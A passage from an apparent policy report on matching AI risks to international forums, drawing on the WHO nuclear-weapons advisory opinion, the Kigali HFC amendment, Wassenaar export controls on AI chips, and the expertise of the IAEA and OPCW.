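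The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a more technical version of the same power. Its parties can tighten the timetable for a chemical the treaty already controls, and this "adjustment" takes effect without ratification. Adjustments the parties agreed in 2007 entered into force in 2008, according to the UN Environment Programme's timeline of the ozone treaties. Adding a new family of chemicals requires an amendment, which is much slower.

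The choice of route depends on whether the forum's founding text covers the harm. If it does, guidance or an amended standard may be enough. If it doesn't, members may be tempted to interpret it broadly and act anyway, but that can fail. In 1996, the International Court of Justice declined a request from the World Health Organization (WHO) for an advisory opinion on the legality of using nuclear weapons, because the question fell outside the scope of the WHO's activities.

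### The health agency and the bomb

On 14 May 1993 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, voted to ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, for an advisory opinion. The Court can give such opinions on legal questions to UN bodies that have permission to ask. The Assembly asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution, given the effects on health and the environment.

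The resolution argued that no health service could do much for the victims of even a single nuclear weapon, so the only remedy was to prevent its use, and that prevention required clarity about the law. Thirty-five states sent written statements, and the Court held hearings in autumn 1995. Some of the states objected that the question was political and had nothing to do with the WHO's proper work.

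In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (8 July 1996), the International Court of Justice agreed that the WHO was authorised to request advisory opinions and that its question was a legal one, whatever the politics behind it. But a specialised agency may ask only about matters within the scope of its activities, and the Court found, by eleven votes to three, that this question fell outside the WHO's.

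The Court began with the WHO's constitution, which lists 22 functions. It read these as allowing the organisation to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and to take measures to protect people if somebody uses them. None of that work depends on whether the use was lawful, since the burns and radiation sickness would be the same either way. The WHO's mandate therefore covered the health effects of nuclear weapons but not the legality of using them.

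The Court then explained that international organisations, unlike states, do not have general competence. Under the principle of speciality, an organisation has only the powers that its members gave it for a particular purpose. It may also have implied powers, which its founding text doesn't mention but which it needs to do its job. The WHO could do its job without a view on the legality of weapons. The Court added that the UN Charter divides work among the agencies and leaves arms and the use of force to the UN itself. If an agency could claim a subject merely because it affected the agency's aims, there would be little point in calling it specialised.

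The Court's replies to other arguments for the request matter for anyone hoping to fit AI into an old mandate. Supporters argued that the Assembly had adopted the resolution by the required majority, but the Court replied that a correct vote can't supply a power the organisation lacks. It read a UN General Assembly resolution welcoming the request as political support with no effect on the WHO's competence. It was prepared to consider the WHO's past practice as evidence of how members understood the constitution, but it found no practice on the legality of weapons and would not count a single contested resolution as such.

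The General Assembly had meanwhile asked the Court a similar question in a resolution of 15 December 1994, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces in its casebook. On the same day that it turned the WHO away, the Court accepted jurisdiction over the Assembly's request and gave its opinion, *Legality of the threat of use of nuclear weapons* (1996).

By the same reasoning, the WHO could study how AI might help somebody start an outbreak and advise health ministries on preparing for one. A WHO resolution on whether armies may lawfully let AI select targets would face much the same objection as the 1993 resolution, however many members voted for it. Much of the useful work on AI is about its effects, so this limit is less severe than it first looks.

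The ruling was also narrow, covering only whether an organisation with a founding treaty could ask the Court for an opinion. Neither the Task Force nor the Counter Ransomware Initiative has a founding treaty for judges to interpret, so their members can add a subject whenever they agree to, and only politics limits them. The Court's interest in practice suggests that a treaty body with years of work on AI and no objection from its members would probably be on firmer ground than one that relies on a single divided vote.

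### From ozone to climate

States can also change a forum's founding text. The parties to the Montreal Protocol amended it to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitute coolants that had turned out to warm the climate. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) describes the last week of talks in detail.

Micronesia and Mauritius made the first proposal for an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Mexico and Canada put forward another a year later. For several years the parties could not agree even to set up a group to discuss the idea, and meetings in 2012 and 2013 ended without a decision on it. In Dubai in November 2015, they agreed to work towards an amendment in 2016. They met in Geneva that April, in Vienna in July and in Kigali, Rwanda, in October, where they adopted the text on the 15th.

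The amendment needed 20 ratifications, which it reached on 17 November 2017 (UNEP, 2017). It entered into force on 1 January 2019, with 65 ratifications by then, according to IISD's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming* (2019). Adoption came seven years after the proposal, and entry into force more than nine years after it. By November 2024 the amendment had 163 ratifications, according to *Kigali Amendment*, a page from the fluorocarbon industry, which puts the projected warming from HFCs in 2100 at under 0.1°C, down from 0.3–0.5°C.

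On the last night Russia, speaking also for Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, raised the objection that had defeated the WHO. It said that HFCs do not harm the ozone layer and therefore fall outside the Protocol's mandate. This was a fair reading of the old text, but the parties were writing a new one, and each state could decide for itself whether to ratify it. Russia also wanted funding for HFC work to be voluntary, but dropped that demand on condition that the meeting's report record its statement. The new text kept HFCs subject to the climate treaties, so that no state could use the change to escape its obligations under them.

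Several things made the extension workable. I think the most important for an official choosing a forum is that governments could control HFCs at nearly the same point as the gases they replaced. HFCs went into the same kinds of refrigerators and air conditioners. Governments already reported production to the Protocol's secretariat and licensed imports and exports of the older gases, so they had officials who knew the trade.

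Since 1990 the Protocol has also had a Multilateral Fund that pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. Richer parties had put $507.5 million into it for 2015–2017. The Kigali decisions extended the fund to HFCs, including compensation for factories that close. The European Union told the final session that many parties had made additional money a condition of agreeing.

The Montreal Protocol had always given developing countries more time than developed ones. In Kigali the parties split each group in two. Developed countries began cutting their use of HFCs in 2019, with a slower start for Russia and four other countries. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024 and cut it to 20% of the baseline by 2045. Ten others, among them India, Pakistan, Iran and the Gulf states, got until 2028 for the freeze and 2047 for the final cut, to 15%. Very hot countries could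 claim an exemption for some equipment where no suitable substitute existed.

A standing panel of technical experts had estimated that, in developing countries, the North American proposal would avoid about 76 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050 and cost the fund $3.4–5.3 billion. India's rival proposal, which had a later schedule, would avoid about 26 billion tonnes and cost $9.3–14.2 billion. Waiting would avoid fewer emissions and cost more, probably because a country that waits builds more factories that it must later convert. The estimates left out some costs, as Saudi Arabia and others complained, but they gave the negotiators common figures to argue over.

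IGSD, an environmental policy institute, reports in *Global Agreement to Phase Down HFCs Enters into Force* that American industry supported ratifying the Kigali Amendment even while the US administration had not said whether it would send it to the Senate. More than forty ministers came to Kigali, so negotiators couldn't stall by saying they had to consult their capitals. The parties could also accept a modest start, because they could later tighten the schedule through adjustments, without another round of ratification.

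Some of these explanations come from delegates who were pleased with the result and had just negotiated through the night, and there is no similar but unsuccessful negotiation to compare with Kigali. But the fund, the licensing system and the split timetables are in the treaty's rules, so an official can check whether a forum being considered for AI has anything like them. For identity fraud, the Task Force has something comparable in the banks and their supervisors. No existing forum has inspectors or licences that reach the companies training frontier models, so an amendment to cover those companies would have to create what the Montreal parties could reuse.

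### Signs of a bad match

A poor match between a risk and a forum's powers is usually visible in a workstream's draft terms, before work begins. An official can ask who is supposed to act on the planned output, what that person would have to do differently, and who would notice if nothing changed.

A workstream that can only publish reports may be adequate when the task is to build scientific agreement. Governments gave the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that task, so it assesses climate science for them and does not regulate. But if a harm calls for inspection or a limit on supply, and the forum offers a report because that is what it can produce, governments may treat the problem as assigned even though nobody is working on the inspection or limit it requires.

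Another warning sign is that no member has to use the forum's output. A document's formal status can be misleading. The Task Force's deepfake study is not binding, but the businesses that received it already had to check their customers, and a supervisor could ask what they had done about the new risk. A code of conduct for AI developers may look much more ambitious and yet have less effect if no member has a regulator with power over those developers. It therefore helps to look at who attends the forum. Finance ministries, for example, can have bank supervisors pursue a matter, but they generally have no authority to delay the release of a model.

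The wording of a proposal can also show that the risk and the forum are a poor match. If supporters need a long chain of reasoning to connect the two, as the World Health Assembly did in going from illness to prevention to the law of war, members who dislike the work can easily object that it falls outside the forum's subject.

Sometimes officials can see a gap in oversight but have no suitable forum to handle it. At a summit in Vilnius in October 2026, the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, which brings together public authorities, banks, technology firms and campaigners, discussed the difficulty of finding out who controls crypto wallets. Its findings, *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), include basic oversight of crypto-assets among the problems that "fall between mandates and belong to no one". Participants asked the coalition to act as a neutral space where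 public and private bodies could close the gap together. The coalition can convene the right people, but the governments and regulators among them would still have to make any rule on wallets.

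## Membership and vetoes in export-control groups

A forum with the right powers over a risk may be unable to use them because the governments that would have to act are not members or because one member objects. Export control has both problems. Export licences are a promising way to control AI hardware, since only a few places make the most advanced chips. But the main group for dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves out China and includes Russia, which can block decisions.

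An official judging a forum's membership needs to know how many of the states that must act are members. The official also needs to know who can block a decision, since members with no part in the risk may have a veto.

### Coverage of the AI chip trade

Governments that want to limit who can obtain advanced AI chips face a supply chain spread across several countries. According to *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, American companies dominate chip design, Taiwan and South Korea make the most advanced chips, and Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and critical machinery. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. China packages and tests chips, refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths and makes its own AI chips.

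Four of the six economies that must act belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so coverage is about 67%. The 42 members named in its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan or China.

The figure depends on what governments want the six to do. If the aim is to keep the chips out of China, China is the customer and its government doesn't need to take part. Four of the other five belong, or 80%, and Taiwan has adopted similar controls from outside, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If the aim is for every government to hold its own AI developers to a safety rule, China has to take part, even if the other five agree.

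Counting states also treats all six as equally important. The UN scientific panel's estimates imply that Wassenaar's members have between 75% and 85% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, depending on where the computing power outside the United States and China is located. For the most advanced lithography machines, coverage is close to 100% because the Netherlands is a member. The calculation is most useful when officials do it for the specific item they want to control.

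Coverage doesn't account for vetoes. Under Wassenaar's consensus rule, any of the 42 members can block a change to the control lists. Thirty-eight of them, including Russia, are not among the six chip economies.

### From COCOM to Wassenaar

Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement because the founders wanted it inside. Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), existed to keep sensitive Western technology from communist states. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and other threats, dates COCOM from 1950 to March 1994. Its 17 members were Japan, Australia and fifteen NATO countries. COCOM had no treaty, and its staff of about 30 worked from an annex of the American embassy in Paris.

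After the Soviet Union collapsed, COCOM's members no longer had a common adversary. In April 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. COCOM's members began negotiating a successor that November and reached agreement in December 1995. The successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 with 33 founding states, including Russia and Ukraine.

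*The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter by Brockmann and Héau from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the change as a move away from controls aimed at a particular group of adversaries. Wassenaar's members try to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons and dual-use goods wherever they occur. This allowed Russia to join, but also meant that members no longer agreed on whom the controls should target.

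China has never applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to a diplomatic source in Vienna cited in *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a 2026 South China Morning Post article carried by The Star. It held five rounds of talks with the Arrangement, the last in 2008. In 2004 it applied to a sister group on missile technology, but the members did not admit it. SIPRI says such applications failed because members were concerned about China's proliferation record and because China's own interest declined. A new member needs the consent of every existing one, so the United States or Japan could block a Chinese application to Wassenaar.

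China still uses the group's work. Its justice ministry has said that some of the items China controls, including drones, come from the Wassenaar list.

### How an item gets onto the list

Wassenaar has one list for munitions and another for dual-use goods, which covers nine areas such as electronics, computers and lasers. To add an item, a government proposes it to the other members. National specialists in the Experts Group then have to settle exactly which versions of the product need a licence. They also consider whether buyers could get the item from countries outside the Arrangement and whether governments could control it effectively. The plenary, which normally meets each December, decides by consensus.

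This process can take up to three years, according to CSIS. Members then have to write the change into their own rules. The European Union published its update for the 2023 plenary's decisions in November 2024, almost a year after the plenary. In a slow case, nearly four years could pass between a proposal and the day European exporters have to apply for a licence.

Even when an item is on a group's control list, the exporter's own government decides whether to license the export. In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, used to make cutting-edge chips, from the Dutch company ASML. These machines were on the Wassenaar list, but the United States reportedly still had to lobby the Dutch government to refuse the licence.

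### The stall since 2022

Because of COVID-19, members held no plenary between 2019 and November 2022. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and both countries were still members. Brockmann and Héau cite reports that Russia then blocked American proposals for controls on certain quantum technologies. The Dutch trade minister expected Russia to block controls on advanced chip-making equipment as well.

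SIPRI notes that members took a long time to agree on new items even without a Russian veto, and by the time they settle on a technical description, the technology may have moved past it.

Members have still made some changes to the lists. In 2023 they added controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components. At the plenary in Vienna on 3–4 December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors. The chair's statement mentions neither AI chips nor quantum computers. Members could apparently still agree on routine changes, but not on the technologies over which they were competing.

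The members also kept exchanging information about arms transfers, which does not require changing the lists. South Korea, one of the six chip economies, took over the chair for 2026. The next plenary, marking the thirtieth anniversary, is due in Vienna this December.

### Matching controls outside the Arrangement

Governments that could not get an item onto the common list began adding it to their national lists. Japan, Spain and the Netherlands adopted national controls on chip-making equipment or other emerging technologies in 2023. Between February and August 2024, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy and Australia updated their lists, most of them to cover chips and quantum computing.

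The United States followed in September with controls on items including quantum computers and chip-making equipment. To encourage other countries to adopt equivalent controls, it offered a licence exception that let American exporters ship to those countries without applying for individual licences. CSIS counted eleven countries that had adopted or announced such controls: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. The scheme covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for all of them.

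The EU had a harder problem because goods move freely inside its single market, which makes one member state's controls easy to get around. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) gives the example of a Spanish company that cannot export a product from Spain to a country outside the EU. It can sell the product without the same control to a customer in another member state, who can legally send it on. The Commission also wrote that, outside a few areas, it had no legal means of adopting uniform controls unless the international groups had agreed on them. The EU itself is not a member of Wassenaar, although every member state except Cyprus is.

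In 2025 the Commission found a way around this. EU law lets it update the common list in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international groups. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission adopted the new list by delegated regulation on 8 September 2025, and its explanatory memorandum acknowledges that Wassenaar's list did not yet include some of these items.

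The additions included quantum computers, advanced computing chips and equipment for making and testing chips, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reported. They are numbered in their own 500 series; quantum computers, for example, are item 4A506. The list took effect in November, after the European Parliament and the member states had two months to object.

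This reading of the law depends on all 27 governments having agreed, so the EU has probably replaced one consensus rule with another that excludes Russia. Days before the Commission adopted the list, Bora and Rueda (2025) had called resistance from larger member states a major obstacle to a coherent European policy. Some member states still keep national lists, and the Commission published a new compilation of them in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

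The Commission nonetheless used the method again in 2026. *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the export software company AEB, describes a list in force since 20 November. The list's 500-series additions include equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography and for cleaning wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips. In a July report to the European Parliament and the Council, the Commission had also argued for keeping its power to amend the list for another five years.

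### Wassenaar minus one

In January 2024, American and European officials began to discuss a more radical remedy called "Wassenaar minus one", which means either removing Russia from the Arrangement or carrying on without it.

Removing Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement is nearly impossible because the group has no procedure for expelling a member, and CSIS notes that a decision to do so would need all 42 votes, including Russia's. The Financial Action Task Force, by contrast, suspended Russia in 2023. Trying to remove Russia from Wassenaar could also alienate other members and lead several to leave.

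Governments could leave the Wassenaar Arrangement and form a new group. That would remove the Russian veto, but many countries rely on Wassenaar's dual-use lists in their own laws, so ending the Arrangement could weaken controls that already work. European governments are also wary of a new group whose controls would explicitly target China, because they fear for their trade and investment there.

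CSIS's third option is to keep Wassenaar as it is and expand licensing arrangements among countries with similar controls. Governments have mostly taken this course. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which covers 2025, reports that Russia's veto led the EU and a growing number of individual states to introduce their own controls on items that members had discussed at Wassenaar. It found no significant effort to dismantle the existing groups.

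### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 list

A group that decides by consensus can still reach agreement with Russia as a member. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, agreed on a list of nuclear goods that they would export only if the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect how the buyer used them. The group was largely inactive from 1978 to 1991.

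After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Much of its equipment consisted of dual-use industrial goods that the suppliers' list did not cover. In 1992 the group adopted guidelines for nuclear-related dual-use goods, and its members agreed to notify one another when they refused a sale. They also made inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear material a condition for supplying items on the original list.

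Iraq was probably not the only reason for the 1992 guidelines, which Brockmann and Héau trace to recommendations from a 1990 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, held before the inspectors made their discoveries. But Iraq gave the suppliers a concrete example of what their list had left out. None of them wanted another country to get nuclear weapons that way, and Russia and the West were then on better terms than they had been for decades.

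The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, including Russia and China. It includes five of the six chip economies, more than Wassenaar does, but AI chips fall outside its nuclear mandate. Agreement has also become harder to reach. In 2022 and 2023 the members could not agree even on a public statement after their plenary, and Russia would accept only a few countries as chair.

The Australia Group, which covers goods for chemical and biological weapons, is the only one of the four main export-control groups without Russia. In 2023 its members added to their control list a chemical used to make weapons. The groups that include Russia also made small additions that year, so this addition is weak evidence that removing Russia would by itself have led to agreement on chips.

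### Pax Silica

The United States could choose its partners from the start in Pax Silica, its coalition on AI supply chains. Seven countries signed the founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India joined in February 2026, and the European Commission signed for the EU in June. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August, whereas the Wassenaar Arrangement has added nine members in thirty years.

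Signing Pax Silica's founding declaration is easy partly because it commits a government to little. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, the declaration introduced no new semiconductor policies. The United States has since announced an investors' consortium and Pax Pass, which is meant to speed trusted shipments of AI goods through Panama. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, told the June summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Pax Silica may help its members secure supplies of minerals and chips, but it would be poorly suited to an agreement to withhold them from anyone.

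Its coverage is no better than Wassenaar's either. Three of the six chip economies signed at the start, and the Netherlands had joined by June 2026. These are the same four that belong to Wassenaar. Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips come from, had guest status at the launch. Leaving out Russia removed a veto but did not bring in Taiwan as a member.

The partners also have little control over the strongest member, the United States. In the month of the launch, it authorised sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers. In June, the month of the summit, the US Department of Commerce made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The declaration did not require Washington to consult its partners about either decision.

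### A wide forum with a veto or a narrow one without China

A wide forum can influence states that never join it. Molnár (2026), the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, said in *General Debate Statement* that it holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries and that anyone may use its lists. Singapore, Israel and Taiwan have adopted similar controls. Even China has borrowed from the lists, although its foreign ministry accuses certain countries of trying to turn the existing groups into a new COCOM. A small group that openly aimed its controls at China would support that accusation and could make neutral countries less willing to copy the controls.

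But admitting the state whose conduct matters also gives it a veto. If China joined Wassenaar, the members could no longer adopt a control meant to slow its chip industry. They might still agree with China on controls against a common threat, such as terrorists obtaining a dangerous AI system, much as rival suppliers agreed on nuclear goods in 1992. A narrow group can act against China without its consent, but China can respond in kind. In 2023 it introduced export controls on graphite and on gallium and germanium, which are used to make chips.

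Some analysts reply that governments do not need a forum for this. CSIS reports that experts see the American system of licence exceptions as the future of export controls and think it already works like a multilateral regime. The record partly supports them, since within about a year a dozen governments had adopted similar controls on technologies that Russia was blocking, and Russia could not stop them.

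These governments still relied on a forum's earlier work. Many of the controls covered items that Wassenaar's members had already proposed and discussed, and the EU based its list on commitments its member states had made as Wassenaar members. Coordination outside a forum also left smaller partners exposed to American decisions. The United States and the Netherlands had cooperated on limits to ASML's sales since 2019, but in October 2023 Washington unilaterally extended its controls to two older generations of the company's machines, according to WorldECR.

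It is also unclear how well the controls worked once governments adopted them. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, China could still get some advanced chips. Smugglers moved them through places such as Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, and data centres in Singapore and Malaysia that ran on Chinese money offered another way to use them. CSIS says that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls and describes nearly 150 others as a "grey zone" with weak oversight. Testifying to Congress as an American export-control official in *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific*, Kendler (2024) accepted that the United States must sometimes act alone, but cited American law to the effect that multilateral controls work best.

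Coordinated licensing is most useful when a few friendly countries make the item and can track where it goes. It has much less effect on what happens inside a country outside the arrangement. If a Chinese developer were about to release a dangerous model, limits on chip exports might have slowed its training, but they could not make the developer test the model or hold it back. Governments would need an agreement that China had joined to do that.

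## Expertise and the nonproliferation bodies

A forum can also fail when its members all agree. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement decided by consensus to control hacking tools. They then spent four years fixing the text, because it also covered routine work that computer security researchers do to protect people.

### The control on "intrusion software"

Governments wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive states. Researchers had recently traced spyware from companies such as Gamma Group, the British and German maker of FinFisher, and the Italian firm Hacking Team to governments that spied on journalists and dissidents.

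Under the members' definition, intrusion software had to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or defeat protective measures, such as the barriers that isolate one program from the rest of a computer. It also had to extract or alter data, or change a program's normal operation so that the program would run instructions from outside.

The members controlled the equipment and software used to generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, along with the specific information needed to develop it, which export controls call "technology". They left intrusion software itself off the list because otherwise a victim with spyware on a phone would have needed a licence to take the phone abroad.

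Most of the trouble came from the control on technology. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser usually proves it by writing an exploit, a short program that gets past the browser's defences and makes the browser run external code. The exploit meets both parts of the definition. An explanation of how to write it can therefore count as technology for developing intrusion software, and a researcher who sends that explanation to a browser maker in another country is exporting it.

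In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to apply the control. Exporters would have needed a licence to export to any country except Canada. The department would normally have refused licences for tools that supported attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. American law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so members of a security team with mixed nationalities might have needed licences to share it with one another.

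Defense Daily reported that legislators, companies and open-internet groups told the department the draft was far too broad. That autumn HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of handling export licences. Researchers at the contest win prizes for finding flaws that the makers can then fix.

In March 2016 the Obama administration decided to renegotiate the control itself. It added two security practitioners to the American delegation, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security and Iain Mulholland of VMware. At the plenary that December, the members agreed only to clarify that the control concerned the command and control of malware. Jim Langevin, a congressman who had led the opposition to the draft, called the change insufficient.

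In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and software that only delivers updates the computer's owner has authorised. The United States published its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

Lack of expertise explains only part of this. European Union countries had applied the 2013 wording since the end of 2014 with much less protest, which suggests that the American draft was also to blame. The control also reached some of its intended targets. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and German prosecutors later charged FinFisher managers with exporting without a licence. Still, a few professional exploit developers could have quickly pointed out the problem, but government specialists had settled the wording in confidential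 meetings, and most researchers saw it only after its adoption.

### Defining a dangerous AI capability

Anyone who tries to put AI on a control list will face the same difficulty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the 1993 treaty against those weapons, asked an expert group to study AI. The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites an experiment in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model. The model then generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic, some related to known chemical weapons. A control on "software able to design toxic chemicals" would also cover the original model and the tools that drug companies use to screen out toxic candidates.

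One way to narrow a control on software is to tie it to a machine. In 2021 the Australia Group, the export-control group for chemical and biological weapons, added a control on software for certain machines that make genetic material. It applies if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data, and an exporter can easily tell whether a product fits this description. The control probably would not cover a general-purpose AI model that gives advice on the same work without being linked to the machine.

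Another option is to count the computing operations a developer used to train a model. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that several governments are settling on thresholds near 10²⁶ operations. A developer can count operations without a biologist, but the count doesn't measure the model's knowledge of pathogens. A small model trained only on biological data could fall far below the threshold and still be more dangerous than a model above it.

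Governments could instead control models that score above a set level on a test of dangerous capability. This threshold is the most closely tied to the harm, but somebody has to design the test, run it and replace it when models become too capable for it. Another lesson of the 2017 exemptions is that drafters need to list the legitimate work that crosses whatever threshold they choose, which they can do only by asking the people who do that work.

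### How to check a forum's expertise

An official can check whether a forum has the necessary expertise before proposing any AI work. The number of staff matters less than how many have tested an AI system themselves and how many know the harm well enough to judge the results.

The public version of a model usually has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. To find out what someone could get from the model by stealing it or defeating the safeguards, testers also need a version without them, preferably before release. No company is required to give such a version to any of the forums discussed here.

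National governments are closer than international bodies to getting access to advanced AI models. An American executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme, centred on cybersecurity, in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release, according to GCSP's article. The order rejects mandatory licensing. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a voluntary European code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The code directs the makers of the most advanced models to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by default. An international forum would therefore have to rely on its members to pass on test results, unless they negotiated access for it.

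AI testing needs secure computers, and the results may need checking in a chemical or biological laboratory. A body that holds unreleased models or lists of their dangerous answers would also be a target for spies. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that the organisation blocked over 17,000 potentially malicious emails in about five months.

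The official should also check whether the budget arrives on time. Late payments forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its reserves in 2025.

The main nonproliferation forums differ widely in what they have:

| Forum | Own staff | Laboratories | Right to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | About 2,500, for all its work | Its own near Vienna, plus a network of national ones | Yes, with wider access in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol |
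| OPCW | About 500 | Its own near The Hague, plus designated national ones | Yes, at declared plants, and elsewhere if a member demands it |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Four | None | None |
| Australia Group | None; Australia's foreign ministry runs it | None | None |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | About a dozen | None | None |

### The nuclear agency after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency had staff and laboratories in 1990 but still missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. States declared their nuclear material and where they kept it. Inspectors measured the material, compared the amounts with the state's records and used seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They could notice if declared uranium went missing, but Iraq also enriched uranium it had not declared, partly in buildings at a site the agency regularly inspected.

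After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to let inspectors go wherever they wanted. The International Atomic Energy Agency had few experts on nuclear weapons, so it borrowed some from states that had built such weapons. In June 1991 its inspectors followed a convoy of trucks carrying equipment for separating uranium with giant magnets, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September they found documents on the design of a nuclear bomb.

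#### New methods and new rights

The International Atomic Energy Agency and its member states made some changes quickly because the existing agreements allowed them. In February 1992 its governing board confirmed that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared sites, and asked states to submit the designs of new nuclear facilities as soon as they decided to build them.

The agency also adopted environmental sampling, a technique from national weapons laboratories. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory checks the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium. About 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are the isotope uranium-235, so a particle with a much higher share must have come from enriched uranium. Such particles can remain even after somebody has removed the equipment and repainted the room.

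North Korea soon showed the limits of better methods. Samples that inspectors took in 1992 indicated that it had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993, the agency requested a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In December 1993 the agency began a review called Programme 93+2, after its starting year and planned length of two years. In 1995 the board approved the measures that needed no new legal authority, and at about the same time the agency opened a clean laboratory for the samples. The remaining measures required states' consent, so negotiators drew up a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997.

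A state that accepts the protocol must report on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there.

#### The cost of the reform

Six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the model text, although almost nobody disputed that the old system had failed. Each state then had to accept the protocol separately. It took effect for most EU members in 2004 and for the United States in 2009. More than 140 states now have it in force, but it remains voluntary. Iran applied it provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021.

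Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency allowed its regular budget almost no real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003, when they approved a substantial increase for inspections. Until then, the agency relied heavily on voluntary contributions, including experts lent and equipment developed by national laboratories. The inspection reform also required states to pass new laws and collect information from companies and universities that had never dealt with inspectors.

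An AI body that tested only the models that developers submitted would have the same weakness as the nuclear agency before 1991. It might test those models well and still miss one that someone had trained in secret. To find that model, it would need other evidence, such as records of chip sales or electricity use, and the right to follow up. Uranium also leaves particles that nuclear inspectors can detect, but inspectors in an empty data centre would find no similar trace of what someone had trained there.

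### The chemical weapons organisation

Of the bodies that deal with chemical and biological weapons, the OPCW is the most similar to the nuclear agency. It carried out 200 inspections of chemical industry sites in 39 countries in 2025. Its scientific advisers have followed AI for more than a decade, but most of its practical work on AI dates from 2024.

That year the OPCW launched a research challenge and selected four projects that use AI to identify chemicals or trace their origin. It co-hosted a conference with Morocco in Rabat that drew 190 participants. In June 2025 it held a workshop with China in Shanghai for 39 participants from 28 states (OPCW, *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management*, 2025). The workshop was its first training programme for member states that focused on AI, and it plans to hold one every year.

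The expert group worked through 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 countries, met three times in person and heard 26 presentations. The European Union and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted one of the meetings, so the subject had support from governments that disagree on most questions of AI governance.

The group published 16 recommendations in March 2026. About half concern the OPCW's own use of AI. Member states must declare certain chemicals and industrial plants, and the group wants, for example, software that can translate these declarations, extract the data and look for inconsistencies, while a person approves each record. It also recommends AI tools for training inspectors and analysing samples.

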